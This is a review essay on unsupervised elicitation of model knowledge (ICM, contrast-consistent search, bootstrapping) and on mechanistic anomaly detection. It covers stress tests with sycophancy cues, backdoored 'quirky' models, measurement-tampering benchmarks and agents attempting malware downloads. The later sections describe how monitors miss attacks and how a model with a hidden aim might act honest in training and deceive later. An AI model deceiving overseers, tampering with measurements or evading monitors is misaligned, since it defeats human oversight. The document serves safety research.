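The majority vote of competent people rarely differs from the truth on a school maths problem, but people disagree about whether moral questions have true answers at all. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* and scored the results in the usual way.

One of these benchmarks, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." On a sample of 2,024, the algorithm's labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models tested, which was better than the corresponding chat models' answers. But the Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of what the participants thought, not a standard of what is right, so the accuracy score measures how well the method predicts the participants' opinions.

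The other main benchmark, ETHICS, divides its questions by moral theory. Its creators recruited English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, required strong agreement, such as four out of five, and discarded ambiguous items. On everyday morality, the algorithm raised the accuracy of one small Llama model from 65% to 86%. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant, it raised accuracy only from 52% to 60%.

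Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak result to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but the labels may be part of the reason. One item compares two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother. In one, he giggles and smiles whenever he is caught. In the other, the game tires him enough that he naps without whining. A model that disagrees with the gold label on this item may be bad at weighing outcomes, or it may just place more value on the nap. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, and discarding ambiguous items removes the questions on which the two kinds of model would most often give different answers.

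Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias by combining human rights with 213 identities in statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". The base models failed to affirm the right in 12.0% of cases, the chat models in 9.9%, and the algorithm's labels in 4.1%. Because "true" is always the correct answer, a lower failure rate could mean less bias or just a greater tendency to answer "true".

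These results are still useful to someone who wants a model to reproduce common moral opinion without paying for new annotations. Like any score measured against majority opinion, they can't show that the model reasons better than the annotators.

### A superhuman task that still has labels

The author-gender benchmark avoids this problem because the bloggers themselves supplied the gold labels. This let ICM score higher than the five hired readers, who were right about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues report that ICM also did significantly better than training the model on the readers' labels.

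Such tasks are rare because they require someone who knows the answer from information that the people judging the case don't have, and who has recorded it honestly. For most of the tasks that motivate label-free methods, no one knows the answer. A blogger knows her own gender, but a programmer who leaves a security flaw in a function usually doesn't know it is there.

The result is good evidence that a label-free method can preserve an ability that people lack, but weaker evidence that it can bring out an ability the model would otherwise not show. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the task, the model answered direct questions correctly about 75% of the time, compared with about 65% in the original experiment. Adding gold examples to the prompt raised this to about 78%. They weren't sure why their numbers differed from the original ones but thought the prompt format might be partly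 responsible. In their version, the model already outperformed the hired readers by some 15 points without any elicitation, and a method had only a three-point gap left to close.

### Simpler techniques with similar scores

Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to know which part of ICM produced the high scores. They used its parts to build methods that need less compute and omit the explicit search for mutually predictable labels, then ran them on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

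The simplest method puts a few examples in the prompt and labels them at random. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought accuracy within one percentage point of prompts with gold labels. The example apparently shows the model the type of task and the answer format, and its label hardly matters. Labels do matter on GSM8K, where accuracy peaked at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with 16 gold-labeled examples.

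A better method, called bootstrapping, reuses the model's own answers. The model first answers questions directly. Eight of its answers then serve as examples in a new prompt, and the answers to that prompt become the examples in a longer one. Between rounds, the researchers can remove contradictions, for instance by accepting only the maths answer the model is most confident in.

| Method | Gap closed, examples in prompt | Gap closed, fine-tuning |
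|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Fine-tuning here means training the model further on the labels that each method produces. The ranges cover the different datasets. The same leaky consistency rule raises the TruthfulQA figures, and the researchers kept it to compare their results with the earlier ones.

These results cast doubt on the original explanation. Wen and colleagues had concluded that their method worked mainly because of mutual predictability, since removing the consistency rule often left the best results intact and only made failures more common. A researcher who mentored the follow-up commented on Wen and colleagues' post that he had become more sceptical of this. Another commenter, who was also replicating the work, found that consistency mattered much more, along with words in the prompts such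 as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" that tell the model which concept to apply.

The experiments show that the compute-heavy search is unnecessary on these datasets, but they don't settle whether the labels need to be predictable from one another. Bootstrapping picks each new label in light of earlier ones, which tends to produce that predictability even though the method never computes U.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not run a direct comparison with ICM, the original method, because they could not get it to work. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell sharply to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65% and gradually declined to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched those of the original experiments, and other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues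 of similar trouble. Their comparison therefore uses the published ICM scores. A stray space at the end of the prompts may have lowered those scores.

With labels, Shrivastava and colleagues could easily have stopped the search at its 75% peak. They declined to report that figure because a user without labels would see no sign that the peak had passed. When to stop is therefore another setting that can be chosen using labels without anyone noticing, and on Alpaca it determined whether the result was good or no better than guessing.

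The near-ties with gold labels also depended on the size of the training set. The original experiments used about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by around ten points. The label-free methods they tested improved less, and in most cases didn't improve or collapsed to 50–55%. They did not test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a model mainly learns how to use knowledge it already has from a small set of gold labels, but learns something new from a large set.

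A later experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 examples, and the version with human labels did better on average than the label-free one. The difference was largest on two difficult parts of RewardBench, whose questions most resemble the intended use. Most of the reward models were close to guessing there, while the one with human labels reached 66%. Compared with a version that had only 512 human labels, the label-free version trained on 5,000 unlabelled examples did better by 6%.

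Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap on datasets like Alpaca and GSM8K "is not a very high bar". Their datasets had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, every example had a definite answer, and no common feature was more salient than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the blog version of their study, that validating methods only on such benchmarks would probably give overoptimistic results. In a comment under the post by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, one of the researchers said he would be persuaded to use such a technique if it solved 90% of the problem on stress tests that resemble the real situation, including new ones built by other people, without exploiting differences between the tests and reality.

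## Datasets built to make label-free elicitation fail

The stress tests this researcher had in mind keep the gold labels for scoring but change the data to resemble tasks for which nobody would have labels. For the code example, researchers could take functions whose flaws they know and attach a reviewer's verdict to each at random. A method that finds flaws should ignore these verdicts. If its answers match the verdicts instead, it has found the wrong feature.

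A low score alone would not show a flaw in the label-free method, because the altered questions might be too hard for the model. Researchers therefore also train a probe on the gold labels. If that probe still does well, the activations contain the answer and the label-free method missed it.

### Probes that followed a word or an opinion

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues applied this design to contrast-consistent search, the probe Burns and colleagues had introduced. They also tested two standard methods for detecting structure in unlabelled data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between "yes" and "no" activations vary most, and k-means sorts the data into two clusters. The results below come from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters.

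The task was to say whether a film review was favourable. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. PCA, k-means and contrast-consistent probes had all scored well on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. PCA and k-means now separated the prompts by which word had been added. So did many of the contrast-consistent probes, some of them perfectly, while others trained from different random starting points did not. Probes trained on gold labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers.

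The word affects the result even though both versions of a question end in it and its effect should therefore cancel when a method compares them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* attributes such failures to leakage, in which the extra feature changes how the model represents the contrast between the two versions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "positive" and "negative" versions differ on one axis by 6 after "Banana" and by 2 after "Shed", and on another axis by +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The usual normalisation subtracts the overall average, 4, from the first axis, which leaves +2 for "Banana" and −2 for "Shed", twice the size of the sentiment difference. The proposed repair averages the two activations of each pair, clusters the questions by these averages, and normalises each cluster separately. It would subtract 6 in the "Banana"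 cluster and 2 in the "Shed" cluster, leaving only the sentiment. But if the clusters happened to match the true and false answers, the repair would instead remove the signal that separates true from false.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that no real dataset is likely to contain anything like the banana feature. In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. All the methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Results were similar for a model trained to follow instructions, although the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to make them equally clear.

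Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for this apparent human simulator. The probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

Another experiment removed that cue. The task was to identify a text's topic, and the prompt contained worked examples answered by Alice but no opinion on the final text. Alice got every topic right except companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answer, while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer. To see the effect, the researchers needed labels from the other topics to decide which end of each probe meant "true".

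Another experiment used no distracting feature. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally raised the methods' accuracy. A probe that tracks the model's knowledge shouldn't need the instruction. On other models the differences were less systematic, but a user without labels would have no principled way to choose the wording.

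Farquhar and colleagues had proved that a probe with the lowest possible loss can represent any property of the questions. These experiments showed that training sometimes finds probes that represent unwanted properties.

### A preference the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues built a test that internal coherence maximization (ICM), their method of searching for mutually predictable labels, was certain to fail. They imagined a user who likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and the gold label always favoured that one. The task description asked only which poem was better. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than random guessing.

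A language model can easily detect the word "sun", but nothing in the prompt connected it with quality. No method could have inferred the preference without labels, so a high score would have been a sign that the labels had leaked. The experiment therefore shows one of the method's limits and serves as a control for its high scores elsewhere.

The search still returns labels when it has no way of finding the intended concept. In a comment under Wen and colleagues' post, someone replicating the work described running the search on everyday moral dilemmas and asking the system to explain its labels. By about halfway through the run, it had settled on a distinction nobody had asked for, between restraint and self-care on one side and assertive, dutiful risk-taking on the other. The commenter compared the search to PCA, which also finds a major source of variation whether or not it is the one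 the user wants.

### Three difficulties in one study

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published tests that cover three ways real data may differ from benchmarks. The data may contain a feature more salient than truth, one answer may be much more common than the other, or the model may be unable to answer some questions with confidence.

| Difficulty | Data | Change or complication |
|---|---|---|
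| Salient feature | Pairs of solutions to GSM8K school maths problems | A professor agrees with one solution, or one has odd punctuation or a different tense |
| Salient feature | LIAR, a set of political statements | Labels for both accuracy and political leaning |
| Salient feature | Civil Comments, comments from news sites | Labels for both toxicity and sexual explicitness |
| Imbalance | GSM8K solutions | Between 0% and 100% correct in training |
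| Imbalance | Ctrl-Z, sequences of ten computer commands | 50%, 99% or 100% safe in training |
| No definite answer | GSM8K solutions mixed with political opinions | Opinions should get middling scores |

Most tests used the 8B version of Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Tests on questions without definite answers used the 70B version, and those for Ctrl-Z used both. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

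The methods included direct questions, prompts with randomly labelled examples, and bootstrapping, which reuses the model's own answers as examples. The researchers also trained probes by contrast-consistent search and PCA. They did not run ICM, which takes far more compute. Easy-to-hard training, which does use some labels, fits a probe to simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applies it to the hard task.

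Prompts and probes with access to the gold labels served as upper bounds on performance. During training, the other methods could not use information about which distracting features the data contained, how common each answer was, or which questions had answers.

### Following the professor and the politics

In the sycophancy test, the prompt included an answer attributed to a professor and chosen at random from the two solutions. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with odd punctuation, and within 2 with a changed tense.

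The political statements in LIAR didn't need an inserted feature, because they already have a political leaning that is uncorrelated with their accuracy. A method that detects only the leaning therefore does no better than chance on accuracy. Every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing. This remained true of almost every method when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, and the only exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA directions.

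On Civil Comments, when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The methods that failed included the PCA ensembles that had worked on LIAR. Choosing between bootstrapping and PCA ensembles would therefore require labels from the task.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever feature is most salient to the model. They infer salience largely from these same results, so the hypothesis does not yet predict which feature the methods will find on new data. Measuring salience before running the methods would make the hypothesis easier to test.

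### Training on mostly safe examples

The normalisation in contrast-consistent search should remove much of the truth signal when nearly all the claims are true or nearly all are false. On GSM8K, contrast-consistent search and PCA did significantly worse than on balanced data when all the training solutions were correct, but as well or better when all were incorrect. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, since the argument predicts worse performance in both cases.

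The Ctrl-Z data are closer to a real safety problem. They come from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o mini carried out computer tasks. In some runs it worked honestly, while in others it tried to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. The label depends on which instructions the agent had and whether its attack succeeded, so no reviewer had to recognise the attack. The filtered dataset has 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, with about two safe sequences for each malicious one.

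When 99% or 100% of the training data were safe, only easy-to-hard training exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model, and the imbalance doesn't affect it because it doesn't use the imbalanced data. But with the 8B model it reached only 0.67, whereas contrast-consistent search had reached 0.75 with the same model on balanced data.

In their post about the study, Canavan and colleagues say the scores were low even on balanced data because of salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that tracked length would barely distinguish them.

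The data also contain a shortcut that could help some methods. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A probe trained on the labels could learn to recognise the weaker model's commands, so the ceiling may overstate how well a probe can detect malice.

Even the 0.75 figure depends on labels to choose the probe's direction. A user with only safe examples can't check the direction against a malicious one, and the wrong choice would turn 0.75 into 0.25.

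### Confidence on questions without answers

A useful method should also show when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the claims as answers to questions and to make sure that none could be objectively right or wrong. An ideal method would score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low, and political claims in between.

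They measured this by relative confidence, the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from variation among the maths scores. If G is the set of maths scores and P the set of political scores, and the two kinds of question are equally common, then

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²]

The following invented scores show what the measure rewards:

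| Behaviour | Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident only on maths | half +1, half −1 | all 0 | 100% |
| Equally confident on both | half +1, half −1 | half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| Separates the topics | near +1, variance 0.1 | near −1, variance 0.1 | 5% |

All the label-free and easy-to-hard methods scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths questions. Contrast-consistent search failed because it separated maths from politics, much as in the bottom row. Bootstrapping treated political opinions as facts and marked all the liberal answers correct.

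These results may not apply to questions whose answers exist but the model cannot find, such as whether a very complicated function contains a flaw. Political opinions look nothing like maths solutions, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this unrealistic difference caused some of the failures. A better test would mix easy and impossible questions from the same subject, but researchers would then need a way to tell which questions the model cannot answer.

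Overconfidence may matter less than it seems. One commenter on Wen and colleagues' post argued that papers on elicitation should report calibration, meaning how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Another replied that uncalibrated elicitation would still be valuable, because developers don't rely on a classifier's stated probabilities. They choose a threshold based on how many false alarms they can tolerate, then have people attack the system to see how much it misses. For a detector of security flaws, this works only while people can recognise false alarms and devise attacks whose outcome they know, so it still requires labels.

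### Attempted repairs

Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, hoping that at least one would track the truth. They used 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or PCA components, and weighted them in two ways.

Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time. If a probe agrees with the ensemble on half or fewer of the examples, the method reverses the probe's answers before adding it. This stops the probes from cancelling one another out, but it can reinforce a feature that many of them share.

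The other scheme uses the easy statements about numbers to identify good probes. Each probe gets a weight proportional to exp((a − 0.5)/0.1), where a is its AUROC on those statements. With two probes, one at 0.9 and one at 0.6, the better one gets 95% of the weight. A related method trains a single probe using the contrast-consistent loss on the hard questions and the labels on the easy ones.

These methods sometimes did better than the existing ones, as the PCA ensembles did on LIAR, but none worked reliably across the tests. Rescaling the probes so that no single one dominated worsened performance on the sycophancy data. The easy labels also can't show whether a probe tracks the truth or what people believe, because everyone knows that, for example, 70 is larger than 50.

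They also tried the repair from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* on the sycophancy data, but it did not appreciably improve accuracy. This may be because the professor names a different number in each question, so the questions may not form the two neat groups the repair needs.

EleutherAI, a research group that studies openly available models, began a project in 2023 to make contrast-consistent search more robust. It tested its method on models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts, and later described the empirical work as largely unsuccessful. The team found no evidence that any method generalised predictably better than the others.

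*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* identifies seven kinds of behaviour that bear on whether a model seeks the truth, and reports potentially effective measures for six of them. Some interventions, including a version of bootstrapping, helped with one or a few of the behaviours, but the improvements transferred very little to the others. Only the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, worked robustly across behaviours. The measures were checked against human judgment or known outcomes, so this project also relied on cases that people could score.

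### Failure without a warning sign

On LIAR, labels made it obvious that the methods were sorting statements by politics. Without labels, a user would have seen only a list of statements marked true or false. Canavan and colleagues warn of such silent failures because people most want label-free methods for tasks where they cannot check a sample of the answers.

A user might look for other signs of trouble, such as disagreement between probes trained from different random starting points. This check would have helped in the banana experiment, where some contrast-consistent probes detected the inserted word and others did not, but not when the prompt stated Alice's opinion, because the probes then consistently tracked that opinion.

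Agreement between different methods is no more reliable as evidence of accuracy. Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if independent. The two methods shared some mistakes, so a user who took their agreement as confirmation would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

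Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data that contain the difficulties expected in the most important applications. They warn that even a method that passes all of their own datasets could fail silently on a real task with a difficulty nobody foresaw.

### How much a failure or a pass proves

Ordinary benchmarks do little to distinguish methods. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a probe based on the idea behind ICM did about as well as contrast-consistent search, and both were often close to the supervised ceiling. Methods perform differently on the stress tests, and one clear failure refutes the claim that a method finds the truth whenever a model represents it.

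It is less clear what a failure shows about the model's knowledge. A professor is usually right about school maths, and nothing in the prompt indicated that this one was right only half the time. If the model was unsure of the answer, believing the professor would have been reasonable, and a probe that tracked his opinion might have been detecting the model's actual view. The supervised ceiling doesn't fully answer this objection, because activations can contain information that the model doesn't use to form a judgment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what people know. The objection is weaker for LIAR, where a statement's political leaning didn't predict its accuracy and the prompt named no authority.

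The failures were also observed only with particular methods and models. Canavan and colleagues tested no method that fine-tunes the model, and their largest model had 70 billion parameters. On Ctrl-Z, easy-to-hard training did much better with the larger of the two models, so some failures may be less severe in larger models. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and a more capable model may also represent people's opinions more strongly.

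Passing a stress test proves less about a method than failing it does. A commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post worried that developers would deploy the smallest fix that works on the latest benchmark, such as adding training examples aimed at the known problem. Once a stress test is public, researchers can also use its labels to choose between methods, and it gradually becomes an ordinary benchmark. New tests built by other people would reduce this risk but would still contain only difficulties that somebody had thought of.

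Canavan and colleagues describe the danger as a feature that is more salient than truth "and which humans are unable to detect". People can detect every distracting feature in their datasets, because someone had to insert or label it before the researchers could show that a method was following it. The mentor of the follow-up work on ICM wrote that his excitement about the method would depend on how it handles cases where an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else. A stress test can imitate this with a known misconception, but not with a mistake that every expert still makes, because the gold label would contain the same mistake.

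## Anomaly detectors tested on planted anomalies

A detector that flags unusual cases might help even where every expert would make the same mistake, because it doesn't have to supply the right answer. Suppose a coding model normally judges a function by tracing what the code does, but judges one function in some other way. A detector could flag that verdict so that reviewers distrust it. To test such detectors, researchers usually train a model to answer some cases in a second way, record which cases trigger it, and compare the detector's flags with that record.

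Christiano set out this approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) report about the diamond in the vault. The approach starts from a set of scenes in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The predictor predicts a diamond in the footage of these scenes for some normal reason, such as a stable arrangement of atoms that keeps reflecting light in the same way. In a new scene, a robber might swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted footage looks the same, but the normal reason no longer explains it, so the detector should raise an alarm.

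Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing, which can occur even when the input looks innocent and may be absent when the input is strange. Christiano acknowledged that he and his colleagues did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. Most experiments use a cruder substitute, measuring how far the activations in a new case depart from those on the trusted set.

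### Measuring the departure

A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Let x be the list of activations in the new case, μ their average over the trusted set, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Then

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

A hypothetical model has only two activations, a and b. On the trusted set, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they are usually high together or low together. The standard deviation is 1.95 for their sum but only 0.45 for their difference.

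| New case | a | b | Straight-line distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Q | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 4.47 |

P is further from the average in straight-line distance, but it fits the pattern. Its activations sum to 4, which is about two standard deviations from normal. Neither of Q's activations is unusual alone, but they differ by 2, which is more than four standard deviations from normal.

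### What counts as normal, and when to raise the alarm

Reviewers' mistakes about the trusted set change the distances. If one in ten trusted cases were really like Q and the reviewers missed it, the difference between a and b would vary more across the trusted set, and Q's distance would fall from 4.47 to 2.45.

The detector needs a threshold distance beyond which it raises an alarm. If the trusted activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 1% of normal cases lie beyond a distance of 3.03. A threshold set there would catch Q with the clean trusted set but miss it with the contaminated one. Choosing 1% requires no labelled anomalies, because it only fixes how many false alarms to accept. Measuring how many anomalies the detector misses requires cases known to be anomalous.

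Even the false-alarm rate can exceed its target. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) built a monitor that applies a version of this distance to the changes in activations from one layer to the next. They tested it partly on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a hidden trigger is in the prompt. They set the alarm using 200 clean examples and aimed for 10% false alarms, but the average rate on their four models was between 12.5% and 15.7%.

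Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC.

### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) was one of the earliest tests of the diamond problem on language models. It introduced four datasets in which each case has several measurements of an outcome. The measurements always match the ground truth in the trusted set, but the untrusted set includes fake positives, which are cases where every measurement indicates success although the outcome is bad.

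In one dataset, short programs simulate a robber and a protector acting on a vault that holds a diamond. Other code might change the vault so that it always reports the right shine and description, and the robber might then take the diamond and leave a rock of the same hardness. In another dataset, the task is to judge whether a function is correct, given the tests it passes. A function that should add two numbers might return twice the first one, which would pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

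A simple anomaly detector is poorly suited to this task because the trusted functions are at most four lines long. Every longer function is therefore unusual in length, but most of them shouldn't raise an alarm if they pass all their tests. One of the better techniques instead trained a probe to recognise cases in which the measurements contradicted one another, on the theory that a failed attempt at tampering leaves the same traces in the activations as a successful one.

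Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on three of the datasets, but none that did so on the function dataset. They couldn't tell whether the techniques or the unrealistic features of the data caused this failure. For the diamond experiments, the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close the best techniques came to the performance of a probe trained on gold labels.

Besides scoring techniques with the hidden labels, the researchers used them to decide which ones to present in the main text. They also left out of the diamond test set cases where the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have reported success even without the diamond there. These cases made up half of the generated data, and a user who didn't know where the diamond was couldn't have removed them. Another dataset consists of stories about an AI told to earn a certain profit, and its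 ground-truth label is GPT-4's judgment of whether the money would really be in the bank.

### Alice, Bob and the name in the prompt

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the usual testbed for these detectors in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. For addition problems, the faulty rule accepts a result if its first digit is one too high. For questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the rule only checks for words such as "not".

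Mallen and colleagues fitted a Mahalanobis detector to Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 without training on any examples of Bob's behaviour.

The detector could have achieved that score from the names alone, without detecting the faulty rule, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) removed this shortcut by using sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like names.

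| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Below the 25th percentile | Above the 75th percentile |
| Names | Four Alice-like names | Twelve other Alice-like and twelve Bob-like names |
| Trained behaviour | Correct answers | Correct answers or the faulty rule, depending on the name |

Since every name in the test set is new to the detector, an unfamiliar name no longer distinguishes Bob's cases from Alice's. The researchers ran the same Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B with the old and the new names. With the new names, it scored the same or worse on every dataset except modular addition, and much worse on many of them. This supports their suspicion that the earlier detectors had been relying on the name.

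### No detector worked everywhere

Johnston and colleagues then tested many combinations of features and scoring rules on two models. Some detectors learned only from the trusted set. Others also had access to the unlabelled test cases, including the anomalies, and could look for ways these varied more than the trusted cases.

| Data available to the detector | Best average AUROC, Mistral 7B | Best average AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
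|---|---|---|
| Trusted cases and unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Trusted cases only | 0.852 | 0.762 |

The lower row is the better guide for catching an anomaly the first time it occurs. The upper row suits less urgent work, where developers collect cases as they arise and gradually improve the detector.

The averages include both near-perfect results and results no better than guessing. The detectors in the next table learned only from trusted cases. They use the local outlier factor, which compares how sparse the trusted cases are around a new case with how sparse they are around its neighbours. One version applies this to activations and the other to attributions, which estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer.

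| Questions | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 |

The activation detector, if chosen for its results on arithmetic, would have done no better than chance on implication questions, and only labels would have revealed this. Running several detectors at once gives little protection, because those based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets and layers. The scores of the Mahalanobis and local outlier detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers. The correlation with an attribution detector was lower, at 0.60, but simply combining activations and attributions didn't improve performance.

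Detectors also did worse on Llama, the more capable model, perhaps partly because Llama had often learned the faulty rules less well.

### Excluding models with nothing to detect

On some datasets, a model didn't learn the faulty rule during training. Johnston and colleagues therefore excluded Mistral's results on modular addition and authorship, and Llama's on science questions, hemispheres and authorship. This is reasonable when the aim is to compare detectors, since there was no anomaly to detect in those cases.

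But nobody could make this exclusion in real use. To measure how well a model had learned its two roles, the researchers asked the same question under an Alice-like and a Bob-like name and checked whether the model's preference moved from the correct answer to the faulty one. This required knowing the trigger and both sets of answers, which a user with an unfamiliar model would not know. The model may well have no anomaly, in which case every alarm is false.

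In one excluded pair, Mistral on modular addition, the model had barely learned to treat the two groups of names differently, yet the activation detector in the table above reached an AUROC of 0.999. The detector must have been responding to something other than a well-learned faulty rule. Perhaps the model's activations encoded which group a name belonged to, even though this hardly affected the answer. Llama's poor score of 0.558 on implication questions is equally hard to interpret. The researchers report that Llama hadn't learned to answer differently there either, so there may have been no anomaly to detect.

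Min and colleagues also left out two combinations of model and backdoor because the planted behaviour appeared even on clean prompts. In both, about 77% of attacks got past the monitor. Including these combinations would have raised the average share of successful attacks from 4.2% to 9.4% on Llama 3 and from 1.3% to 6.8% on the larger of two Qwen models. The reported averages therefore omit a fault that a user would particularly want to know about. If a model misbehaves on ordinary prompts, the examples used to define normal behaviour may already contain the misbehaviour.

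### Unusual, wrong and harmful

The gold label in these experiments records how the model was prompted to answer, not whether the answer is wrong. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer by luck. Johnston and colleagues scored their detectors separately on questions where Alice and Bob would agree and where they would disagree. The best Mistral detector had an AUROC of 0.926 when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.964 when they disagreed. The best Llama detector did slightly better when they agreed, at 0.806 against 0.766.

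The detectors therefore flagged Bob's cases almost as readily when his answer was correct as when it was wrong. This counts as success on the benchmark, and a developer looking for unreliable reasoning might agree. But for a reviewer who wants to know which functions have been misjudged, flagging a correct answer is a false alarm. In the introduction to an interview with Mark Xu, who developed the approach with Christiano, Filan (2023) describes the relation between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour as one of the approach's core problems.

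A detector might also classify harmful behaviour as normal. A model with a hidden aim could answer honestly during training because honesty served that aim, then deceive people later for the same reason. ARC hopes that the mechanisms would still differ. In training, the model's answers would vary with its beliefs while its decision to be honest stayed fixed, whereas in use they would vary with its strategy. Whether a detector could find this difference depends on how the explanation divides the model's processing into parts, which ARC had not yet worked out.

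Missed attacks and false alarms have very different consequences. Suppose a monitor handles 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. If it catches 95% of the attacks and raises false alarms on 15% of the other requests, it flags 95 attacks and 14,985 harmless requests. Min and colleagues' monitor responds to an alarm by returning a safe fallback message, so about one harmless request in seven would go unanswered. If a specialist instead reviewed each flag for ten minutes, the work would take about 2,500 hours.

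A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless requests but let more attacks through. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attack. Converting a Mahalanobis distance into a probability of attack requires labelled attacks and harmless requests, in roughly the proportions that occur in use. Mallen and colleagues add that a detector fitted to easy questions may treat honest answers to hard questions as abnormal, which makes the threshold harder to set.

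People also have to act on a flagged case. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on that case, but acknowledges that this may be inadequate when the shutdown could cause a catastrophe or when nobody can supply reliable supervision for it. Johnston and colleagues conclude that their methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests.

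### Looking for anomalies that nobody planted

ARC recommended backdoors as a test because the experimenter knows which inputs contain the trigger, so every input is labeled and it is easy to tell whether a method works. ARC also suggested more natural tests. For example, a character in a story might give a wrong answer because the model lacks the information to answer correctly, or because the model predicts that the character wouldn't know the answer. These cases have no trigger, so researchers would need another way to establish which mechanism produced the answer before they could score a detector.

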